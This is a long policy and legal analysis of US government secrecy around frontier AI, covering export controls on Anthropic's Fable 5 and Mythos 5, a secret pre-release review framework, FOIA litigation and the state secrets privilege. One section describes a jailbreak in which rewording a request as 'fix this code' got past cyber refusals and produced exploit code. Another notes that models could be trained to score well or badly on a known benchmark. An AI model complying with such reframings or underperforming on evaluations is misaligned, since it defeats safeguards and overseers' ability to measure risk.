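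Secrecy would do more harm to civilian uses of AI than it did to those of nuclear energy, where only a small number of companies needed the information. Frontier AI is already a mass-market product, and the same training method can improve a medical assistant, a coding tool and a cyberweapon. Companies could still sell models developed in secret, but universities and smaller firms would find it harder to check those models or build on the research.

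The United States' lead in AI may be too short for secrecy to protect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best available model, on many tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. The best open-weight models are still only months behind the best closed ones. Supporters of secrecy could argue that leaks keep the gap small and that better protection would widen it. That may be partly true. But if foreign companies can close most of the gap through their own research, a secrecy law would slow American scientists more reliably than their rivals.

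### Voluntary review before publication

The most successful case of nuclear secrecy came in 1940, when physicists held back a paper on graphite before any law required it. Leo Szilard urged his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish the measurements. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, according to Szilard, but eventually agreed. The arrangement worked because only a few scientists had the relevant results and most of them feared a German bomb.

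Cryptographers tried a more formal version in the 1980s, after the secrecy orders against George Davida and Carl Nicolai had caused a public outcry. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought together mathematicians, computer scientists and lawyers to find a compromise. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the restrictions were unnecessary and would harm research.

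The system avoided a court fight over prior restraint, but it depended on goodwill and became less important as open research grew. A dispute in 1989 showed that a voluntary request can put strong pressure on a company and still fail easily. Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle about two new encryption methods. The agency objected to publication, and Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed to withhold the paper. One of the paper's reviewers then gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

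The government can also require review by contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for approval. He had published a book without doing so, and the Court let the government take his profits. An AI company might accept a similar condition in return for classified information, security help or a defence contract. Its researchers would then have a much weaker constitutional claim than scientists who had made no such agreement.

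AI developers already show some research to officials informally before publishing it, as Anthropic did with its attack on HAWK. A permanent system could do the same for the few papers that describe dangerous capabilities or major gains in efficiency. It would need reviewers who understood the work, a deadline of perhaps a few weeks, and a clear right for authors to publish if they disagreed. Reviewing every AI paper would be impractical, because researchers now write tens of thousands a year.

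Voluntary review of papers by officials before publication would restrict freedom much less than a born secret law, but it would do little about espionage. The leading companies have largely stopped publishing their most valuable methods. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry most about leaks from conversations, weak procedures and spies inside the companies, and reviewing papers would catch none of these.

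## Can export controls keep an AI model or its research from being shared?

Export controls can stop an American company from sharing an AI model or an unpublished method with foreigners, including foreigners on its own staff. But the current regulations do not cover research that a company publishes openly, and no court has decided whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

### How export law covers information

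Export controls restrict the movement of technology and information, as well as goods, across borders (Cremean, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations. These define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use a product, which can include a blueprint or an engineer's spoken explanation.

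An export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in the same office, the regulations treat that as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents, so a licence requirement can work like a secrecy order that exempts them.

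The regulations do not generally ban publication because they exclude "published" information, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. This includes papers on open websites and manuscripts that authors send to journal reviewers in the hope of publishing them. A related exclusion covers fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish the results and have accepted no secrecy conditions. A company might therefore need a licence to explain an unpublished method to a Canadian, but not to post the method online.

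### Letters to a single company

BIS normally controls products and technology by adding them to a public list. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for the exports it describes, even if they didn't need one before. BIS has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. BIS does not publish the letters, although public rules often follow. *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, mentions letters to the chipmaker Nvidia as recently as 2025.

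These letters are useful in an emergency because officials can act within hours and don't have to describe a security flaw to the people who might exploit it.

Outsiders cannot easily check export licensing decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications, licensing decisions and related information from the public, including people who file FOIA requests, unless the secretary of commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. This rule binds officials and does not stop a company from talking about its own case. The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can demand the information.

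The Act also exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary or badly reasoned. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend export restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had linked to forced labour. The company argued that the Act did not allow restrictions on human rights grounds. The court said it could intervene only if the department had violated a specific and unambiguous command in the statute.

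### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who were looking for weaknesses in their own software. American and British officials had tested Fable's safeguards before the release.

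On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence for any foreign access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report. The maximum prison sentence under the Act is 20 years, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (June 2026)* (2026).

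The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit seeking government records on AI. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos without a licence. More than a hundred American companies and agencies gained access, according to Business Law Today. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners the same day. OpenAI did this at the government's request, without any public order.

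Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious flaws in its safeguards, and provide computing power for government research. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, describes commitments of this kind as conditions of Fable's return. Anthropic presents them as partly a continuation of its earlier work with the government. Both accounts could be true, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse while negotiating under a ban on its best product.

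### Two accounts of the security flaw

The dispute began after researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak" for Fable, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House.

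David Sacks, who was by then no longer the president's AI adviser, gave the fullest statement of the government's case. He said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort after it refused. Their concern was reasonable in principle. Anthropic itself says Mythos is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was the same model behind stronger filters, so a jailbreak that removed them completely would have given criminals and foreign spies a very powerful tool.

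Anthropic denied that the jailbreak did this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic's account of 30 June was more detailed and slightly less favourable to the company. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interfered more often with ordinary programming.

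Katie Moussouris, a well-known outside cybersecurity specialist, supported Anthropic. After the company privately showed her the Amazon research, she concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. According to a commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, Fable had refused to review code for security problems but agreed when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". Programmers defending their own systems make such requests every day. Moussouris's opinion is not an independent review, because Anthropic chose her and controlled what she saw, but it is better evidence than anything the government has offered in public.

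The two sides also disagree about how the order came about. CEPA reports that Anthropic denies officials ever genuinely asked it to cooperate. Sacks said the company refused a request.

### What the public never learned

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of those who had prepared them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They offered to hear some of the answers in a classified meeting.

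The government does not appear to have published its evidence. Protect Democracy told the court in September that neither the names of the trusted partners nor the criteria for choosing them were public. That secrecy is harder to justify than secrecy about the jailbreak, because publishing the selection criteria would not have helped anyone attack a computer.

The missing criteria mattered more because Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. In February it had refused to loosen contract terms that barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump told agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to officials applying export controls selectively to a company out of favour. Nobody has shown that the order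 was retaliation. But if other models could do the same, officials needed to explain why they restricted only Anthropic's, and their letter gave no reason.

### Was the order lawful?

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. A law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, he separated three things that officials might have been trying to control:

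- The model weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users.
- Some of the model's answers might count as technology if they contained information necessary for developing controlled products, such as tools for cyberattacks.
- Access to the running model was the hardest to justify, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet.

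Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which legal powers Lutnick had used. The letter named the models themselves and restricted all foreign access to them, so it depended on the weakest of his three theories.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this theory probably fails. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that a chance to see technology is a release only if it reveals the technology. Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights, source code or design.

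The government's best reply is that users can learn more than this suggests. In "distillation", a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That is a good answer. Distillation also gives officials little reason to cut off a Canadian lawyer who asks a few questions a day. At most, it would justify restricting customers who query the model on an enormous scale.

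BIS had also taken the opposite position for years. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to some remote access. Critics of the order argue that the bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence than the bill, since members of Congress sometimes vote for a bill just to remove doubt.

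The two powers that Lutnick cited raise further problems. One lets BIS send letters about exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown acknowledges that the models' hacking abilities made that risk believable, but found no precedent for using the power to restrict every foreigner in the world. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had first consulted other agencies and the public, as they believed the Act required.

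Anthropic might also have invoked the exclusion for published software. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible because so many people could use Fable, but it seems doubtful because users could only ask the model questions, not download it or pass it on.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that had built its litigation software on Fable, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company called the harm to its business "existential". Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. It also cited a different statute, which gives the president emergency sanctions power but does not allow restrictions on "informational materials". The second argument was weaker because Lutnick had not used the sanctions power.

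Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on any of these questions. Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm, quotes one of its lawyers in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) as saying that every business built on American AI still faces the same threat. Commerce could send another such letter at any time. As with patent secrecy orders, the government can end a case it might lose by lifting the restriction, and a company that has its product back has little reason to keep suing.

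### Foreign researchers and publication

A letter could more easily stop a laboratory's foreign staff from doing research than stop foreign customers from using a model. Researchers handle weights, source code and unpublished training methods, and showing any of these to a foreign colleague looks much more like a release of technology than letting a customer use the model does. Even the Harvard essay accepts that giving an employee access to the weights is probably a release.

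Rozenshtein warned that a control like the June order, which covered Anthropic's foreign employees, could shut out some of the people needed to fix the flaw and, in the long run, make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad. The letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos, the less protected version of the model. For the next four days, they still needed a licence to work with the safer version.

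A future letter could be legally stronger if it covered only unpublished training code and only Chinese and Russian nationals, since that would fit the military intelligence power much better than a worldwide ban. It would still remove many researchers from their projects, because many Chinese nationals work at American laboratories. Unlike classification under the current executive order, the letter would not require the government to own the research or have paid for it. The laboratory's American staff could continue the work and discuss it freely among themselves.

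Stopping publication would be much harder. Once a company posts a method or a set of model weights for anyone to use and share, the regulations no longer cover it. A company that had already received a letter might still hesitate to publish, because a mistake about whether the exclusion applies could lead to prison and the courts offer little help in advance. BIS wrote the exclusion and could try to narrow it, as it did for encryption software in the 1990s, but it would again face the free speech objection that Daniel Bernstein raised then.

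The exclusion mostly protects universities and developers of open-weight models. It is of little use to a company like Anthropic or OpenAI that wants its foreign researchers to work on a secret method, because the company would first have to make the method available to its competitors.

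## What has the government kept secret about its review of frontier AI models?

The government has withheld the test that determines which AI models it wants to review, the rules of the review, and the names of the organisations that get early access to those models. Of these, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 describes only the test as classified. For three months, officials kept the rules secret simply by not publishing them. They claimed a national security exemption in late October, after a nonprofit sued for the text.

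### What the order makes secret

Section 3 of the White House order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a test and a review. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security Departments share the work, with Defense acting through the NSA.

The review uses a "classified benchmarking process" to test models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director must consult other officials before setting the threshold for a covered frontier model.

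The review is a "voluntary framework" that lets a developer do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other "trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids

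The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than a month.

Under the last part of section 3, the order cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". As Just Security points out, the administration would have needed a statute to create such a requirement lawfully, and the order relies on none. Formally, then, a company can decline the review and still release its model.

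In practice, refusing could be risky. In June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's best models offline. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Gao (2026) quoted Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji, who thought companies would have no room to refuse once the White House decided that a model threatened national security. That may be too strong, because no company is known to have refused and a court might side with one that did. Still, the action against Anthropic gives developers good reason to cooperate.

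The order uses the word "classified" only once, to describe the "benchmarking process". That process produces the threshold, so the threshold is presumably secret too. The order does not describe the framework, the choice of partners or the legal basis for the review as classified. Officials could still classify parts of them under President Obama's Executive Order 13526, because the information is the government's own.

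### What leaked about the framework

On 4 August, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, showed the framework to a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Gao counted more than ten companies and reported that it was unclear whether the text was final. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies had agreed to the arrangement.

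The first public details came from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios' *Scoop* that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release.

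The sources also described how the review would work. Developers would store a model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, keep detailed logs of who used it, and limit their own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

If these accounts are right, the framework is narrower than the order suggested, since the order covers "AI models" above a cyber threshold without distinguishing between open and closed ones. Nolan noted that excluding open models leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. But Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review anyway, and the NSA can download their models after release. Leaving out American open models is a bigger gap, because a review before release is the only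 chance to find a dangerous ability while the developer can still keep the weights private.

The limit on employees' use of the model could be the most important rule in the framework. AI companies use their best models internally for months before selling them, and a recent break-in at the AI company Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model. A strict limit would reduce the risk of such incidents for up to 30 days but slow the company's own research. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework bars most employees from using the model or only calls for a list of those who do.

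It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. Conner said it was an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. British officials tested Fable's safeguards before its release in June, so a ban on such sharing could remove one of the few government testers outside the American executive branch.

### The reasons for withholding it, and the objections

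The White House first explained the secrecy by saying it had no duty to publish. An unnamed official told Axios, in a remark quoted by Protect Democracy, that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order indeed does not require publication. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

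Some secrecy is easier to justify. A list of trusted partners would show foreign spies which companies to attack if they wanted access to an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers, so officials have reason to hide how they store that information. Companies may also be more open about a model's weaknesses if they trust officials to keep the conversation private. These reasons justify withholding names, security details and test results, but not the whole framework.

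Critics with very different views on AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, said a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency to do the work where people could see and question it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than President Biden's rules. Nolan reported all three objections in the week of the meeting. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

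Thierer's description and the Center for American Progress's charge that the framework is "voluntary" in name only both go further than the evidence. Nothing that has leaked gives officials the power to block a release. But these charges are hard to rebut while the framework is secret. If it contains no such power, the government could easily show that by publishing it.

Smaller companies that build open-weight models told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model at all. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Others might gain from being excluded, since they would avoid a month's delay and the cost of extra security. OpenAI and Google have seen the rules, but small companies have not, so they cannot plan for either outcome.

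### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework through FOIA. The law's nine exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to (Congressional Research Service, 2020), so an agency can usually choose to release an internal policy even when it could lawfully withhold it.

On 7 August the group sent requests to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the text of the framework and for records identifying the companies involved and the legal authority for the review. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a programme announced in July in which the government and AI companies find and fix software flaws.

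Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a FOIA request, but ten calendar days to decide whether to process it faster. The cyber office said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the export control bureau did not acknowledge the requests within ten days, and the science office asked the group to deliver its request another way.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the agencies to respond by the end of the month. It argued that a later response would not be useful, because new models were already going through the review and California's legislature was about to vote on its own AI standards. Judges have sometimes set such deadlines, for instance to make records about the census public before the count ended.

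The group also argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, citing the official's remark, the fact that private companies had seen the text, and the order, which describes only the benchmark as classified. The remark is weak evidence because it came from an unnamed official speaking to a reporter. The companies' briefing is better evidence because officials may show classified information only to people with a security clearance. Some company representatives may have had clearances, but the administration invited them to discuss a policy for their industry and did not describe the briefing as classified.

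In mid-September the science office released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced the first 20, which officials had blanked out almost completely. Marcus, an AI critic, learned little from the release except that Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

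Protect Democracy then agreed to narrow its request. On 30 October the cyber office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the September agreement. But Protect Democracy's lawyer had said she expected a deal on a production schedule, so the government may have kept to the agreement by explaining its refusal on time.

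The government's answer included a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, is the only record the government cites for its legal authority.
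- The other 28 records, 46 pages in total, are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

The dates show that officials were approving trusted partners five weeks before they finished the framework and were still doing so in September. This suggests that the review was in regular use while the public was asking what it involved. The government listed no document setting out terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. Either no such document existed or the search missed it. FOIA does not require an agency to create a document to answer a request.

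### Do the exemptions fit?

The government used four exemptions.

| Exemption | What it protects | Records withheld under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The framework and the messages about trusted partners |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps confidential | The framework and the messages about trusted partners |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government | The messages about trusted partners |
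| 5 | Internal advice and other privileged communications | The framework and the draft order |

Exemption 1 would be the hardest for Protect Democracy to overcome, because judges rarely overrule an agency on classification. In its letter, the government said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That phrase matches none of the three classification levels, since Secret requires "serious" damage and Top Secret "exceptionally grave" damage. The wording may be careless, but it would be surprising for officials to go through the framework at a meeting with technology companies if disclosing it were that dangerous.

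Officials may have classified the framework after the August meeting. Executive Order 13526 lets them classify a document that someone has already requested under FOIA, but only if the head of the agency, the deputy or a designated senior official takes part in the decision or directs it. The framework may also have been partly classified all along because it describes the benchmark, in which case the official who called it unclassified was wrong. The government should then be able to release the other parts, since FOIA requires an agency to separate what it can release from what it cannot. The government said no part of the 60 pages could be separated.

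For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. This law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and protects that information from disclosure. It could plausibly cover some details that AI companies sent to the government, but it is hard to see how it would cover rules the government wrote itself.

Exemption 4 has a similar limit. According to the Department of Justice's guide, the exemption covers confidential commercial information only if it was "obtained from a person", which includes a company. The government said it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the names, since OpenAI would not want Anthropic to see its customer list. It would not justify hiding the criteria officials used to choose among those customers.

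Exemption 5 protects officials' frank advice while they are still debating a decision. That probably covers the draft order from May, but not the framework if officials were already applying it in final form. The government also claimed the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal trial judge in Washington rejected that claim for an unclassified directive on foreign aid because President Obama's administration had circulated it widely as government policy. Protect Democracy could argue that the Trump administration went further by showing the framework to people outside the government, but another trial judge would not have to follow the 2013 decision.

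The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these exemptions by early December 2026, when the framework was still unpublished. The judge can read the seven pages in private before deciding. If the judge rejects only the claims under Exemptions 3 and 5, the government can still withhold the framework under Exemption 1.

### Secrecy without classification

Until October, the government kept the framework from the public without claiming that it was classified. It could do this because the framework was voluntary. An agency must normally publish a draft and take comments before it binds companies with a new regulation, but officials can share the terms of a voluntary arrangement with only the companies they invite.

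The companies themselves have little reason to publish the terms, because they depend on the same officials for government contracts, early answers about their models and approval of their chosen partners. The order's nondisclosure terms mainly protect the developer's secrets, but they could also keep both sides from describing what happened during a review. It is unclear whether the companies promised to keep the framework itself confidential. If they did, a company that broke the promise might lose the government's goodwill or face a claim for breach of contract. Its employees would not face prosecution for leaking classified information unless the text was classified.

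This kind of secrecy has fewer rules than classification. Officials who decline to publish a document do not have to identify any damage that publication would cause or set a date for the secrecy to end. The ban on classifying information to restrain competition also does not apply to them. That ban would be especially relevant because the largest AI companies have seen the framework, while many of their smaller rivals have not.

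FOIA is the main remedy, but it is slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request, long enough for officials to finish five 30-day reviews. Protect Democracy got its refusal in 84 days, but it had experienced lawyers and sued within a month.

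An unclassified secret is easier to expose than a classified one. Someone who attended the August meeting could describe the framework to a reporter with much less legal risk, and several people evidently did. A judge would also have less reason to defer to the government, so officials have an incentive to classify a document once someone sues for it, whether or not its contents have become more dangerous.

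### Could the government publish the procedure and keep the test secret?

The government could keep the benchmark classified, as intended under the order, and publish the procedure around it. This would be better than the current arrangement, because most of the security arguments apply only to the benchmark.

If developers knew the exact tasks in the benchmark, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the scores would mean little. The tasks might also contain unfixed software flaws that the NSA has found. A developer that knew the precise threshold could more easily keep its model just below it. But this secrecy also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the benchmark measures real danger. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing a general description of the skills they test, such as finding unknown flaws or breaking into a network without human help.

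Publishing the review procedure would carry much less risk, because it would not help someone build a cyberweapon or steal a model. Officials could disclose who may submit a model, who reviews it, how long each step takes, how they choose trusted partners, and what happens if they find a serious problem. They could leave out the partners' names and how they protect the models, but still publish the number of partners and the industries they come from. A company rejected as a partner could then check whether officials had followed their own criteria. This matters because the administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic only months earlier.

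Officials could revise a public framework as often as a private one, so publication would not have to leave them with fixed rules that AI outpaces, as they might fear. Companies would at least know when the rules had changed. Officials might also worry about showing developers how to avoid review, but the leak in August already revealed that a developer could do so by releasing its model openly.

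If the leaked accounts are accurate, publishing the framework would still leave a small company unsure whether its model was "state-of-the-art" or posed a "national security risk". It would have to ask the government, as the companies at the August meeting presumably can. But it would know whom to ask, and critics could press officials to define the terms.

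## Can the state secrets privilege keep courts from reviewing the government's use of AI?

The state secrets privilege can stop a court from reviewing how the government uses an AI system, because officials can withhold the evidence a lawsuit depends on. But the privilege applies only if a judge accepts the government's claim, and some suits can continue without the secret evidence. The government has less freedom to withhold evidence in a criminal trial, where doing so can make it lose the case.

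### A bar on lawsuits and a rule about evidence

Lawyers use the phrase "state secrets" for two doctrines. One stops courts from hearing certain suits at all. It comes from *Totten v. United States* (1876), in which the estate of a Union spy from the Civil War sued for his pay. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the spy and the government had agreed to secrecy, and a trial would inevitably have broken that agreement.

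In 2011 the Court extended this idea to a dispute over a stealth aircraft. The government said its contractors had failed to deliver, and the contractors blamed the government for not sharing what it knew about stealth technology. Elsea and Liu explain that the Court refused to help either side because it could not resolve the dispute without revealing the technology. An AI company that secretly supplied a model to an intelligence agency would run a similar risk in a contract dispute with the agency. A person harmed by the model never agreed to secrecy, so *Totten* should not block her suit.

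The other doctrine removes particular evidence from a case. It comes from *United States v. Reynolds*, the 1953 case about the military air crash, and it is the main obstacle for people who want to challenge the government's use of AI.

### How the government claims the privilege

A claim under *Reynolds* has three steps:

1. The head of the department that controls the information makes a formal claim, after considering the matter personally. A private company cannot do this. If someone sues an AI developer over its secret government work, the government has to enter the case and make the claim itself.
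2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose matters that should stay secret for the sake of national security.
3. If the judge accepts the claim, the court cannot order disclosure, however badly the other side needs the evidence.

The Supreme Court told judges not to insist on seeing the evidence, even alone in their chambers, if they are already satisfied that a state secrets claim is valid. Judges often rely on sworn, sometimes classified, statements from officials that describe the evidence and the harm disclosure would do. Classification alone is not enough to support a claim. An appeals court pointed out, in a ruling covered by the Federation of American Scientists' *Appeals Court Curbs Use of State Secrets Privilege*, that presidents could otherwise escape the courts by classifying whatever embarrassed them.

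The Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's claim in *Reynolds* without reading the accident report, partly because the widows could question the surviving crew. Decades later, the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report online. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own orders required. She and others asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the report contained nothing about secret equipment and that the Air Force had committed fraud.

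They lost. An appeals court held in 2005 that the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as truthful, and the trial judge thought details of the aircraft's engineering might have been sensitive at the time. But the report also contained the evidence of negligence that the widows had wanted, and a judge who had read it in 1953 could have removed the technical details and given them the rest.

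### How missing evidence can end a case

In theory, a trial goes on without the privileged evidence. In practice, courts dismiss suits in three situations:

- The person suing cannot prove the basic elements of her case without the secret evidence. In *Halkin v. Helms*, people who accused the NSA of intercepting their messages lost for this reason.
- The defendant needs the secret evidence for a valid defence. The FBI won a suit in 1984 from a rejected job applicant after judges read its secret reason for turning him down.
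- The secrets are so central that any trial would risk exposing them. A covert CIA officer could not sue the agency for racial discrimination because the case would have revolved around its methods.

In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men said the CIA had secretly flown them to countries where interrogators tortured them. They sued a Boeing subsidiary, which they accused of planning the flights. The government intervened before the company answered the complaint. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the case by six votes to five.

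The majority was willing to assume that both sides could argue their case without privileged evidence. It still thought a trial would create an unjustifiable risk of revealing how the CIA worked with companies and foreign governments. An AI company that helped an agency with surveillance could benefit from the same reasoning, even if much of the evidence against it was public.

### Two Supreme Court decisions in 2022

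In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantanamo Bay detainee wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The prison's location had been public knowledge for years, but the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm it because official confirmation could make foreign partners doubt the CIA's promises of secrecy. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in dissent that the decision might save the government some embarrassment but would not "safeguard any secret", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In one week at the US Supreme Court, state secrets prevail twice*. After this ruling, the government could claim the privilege over information about an AI surveillance model even if that information had leaked.

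*FBI v. Fazaga* concerned Craig Monteilh, a paid informant who spent time in Southern California mosques in 2006 and 2007. Three Muslim men sued in 2011, alleging that the FBI had used him to spy on people because of their religion. The FBI said it had focused on fewer than 25 people and was looking for terrorist recruitment.

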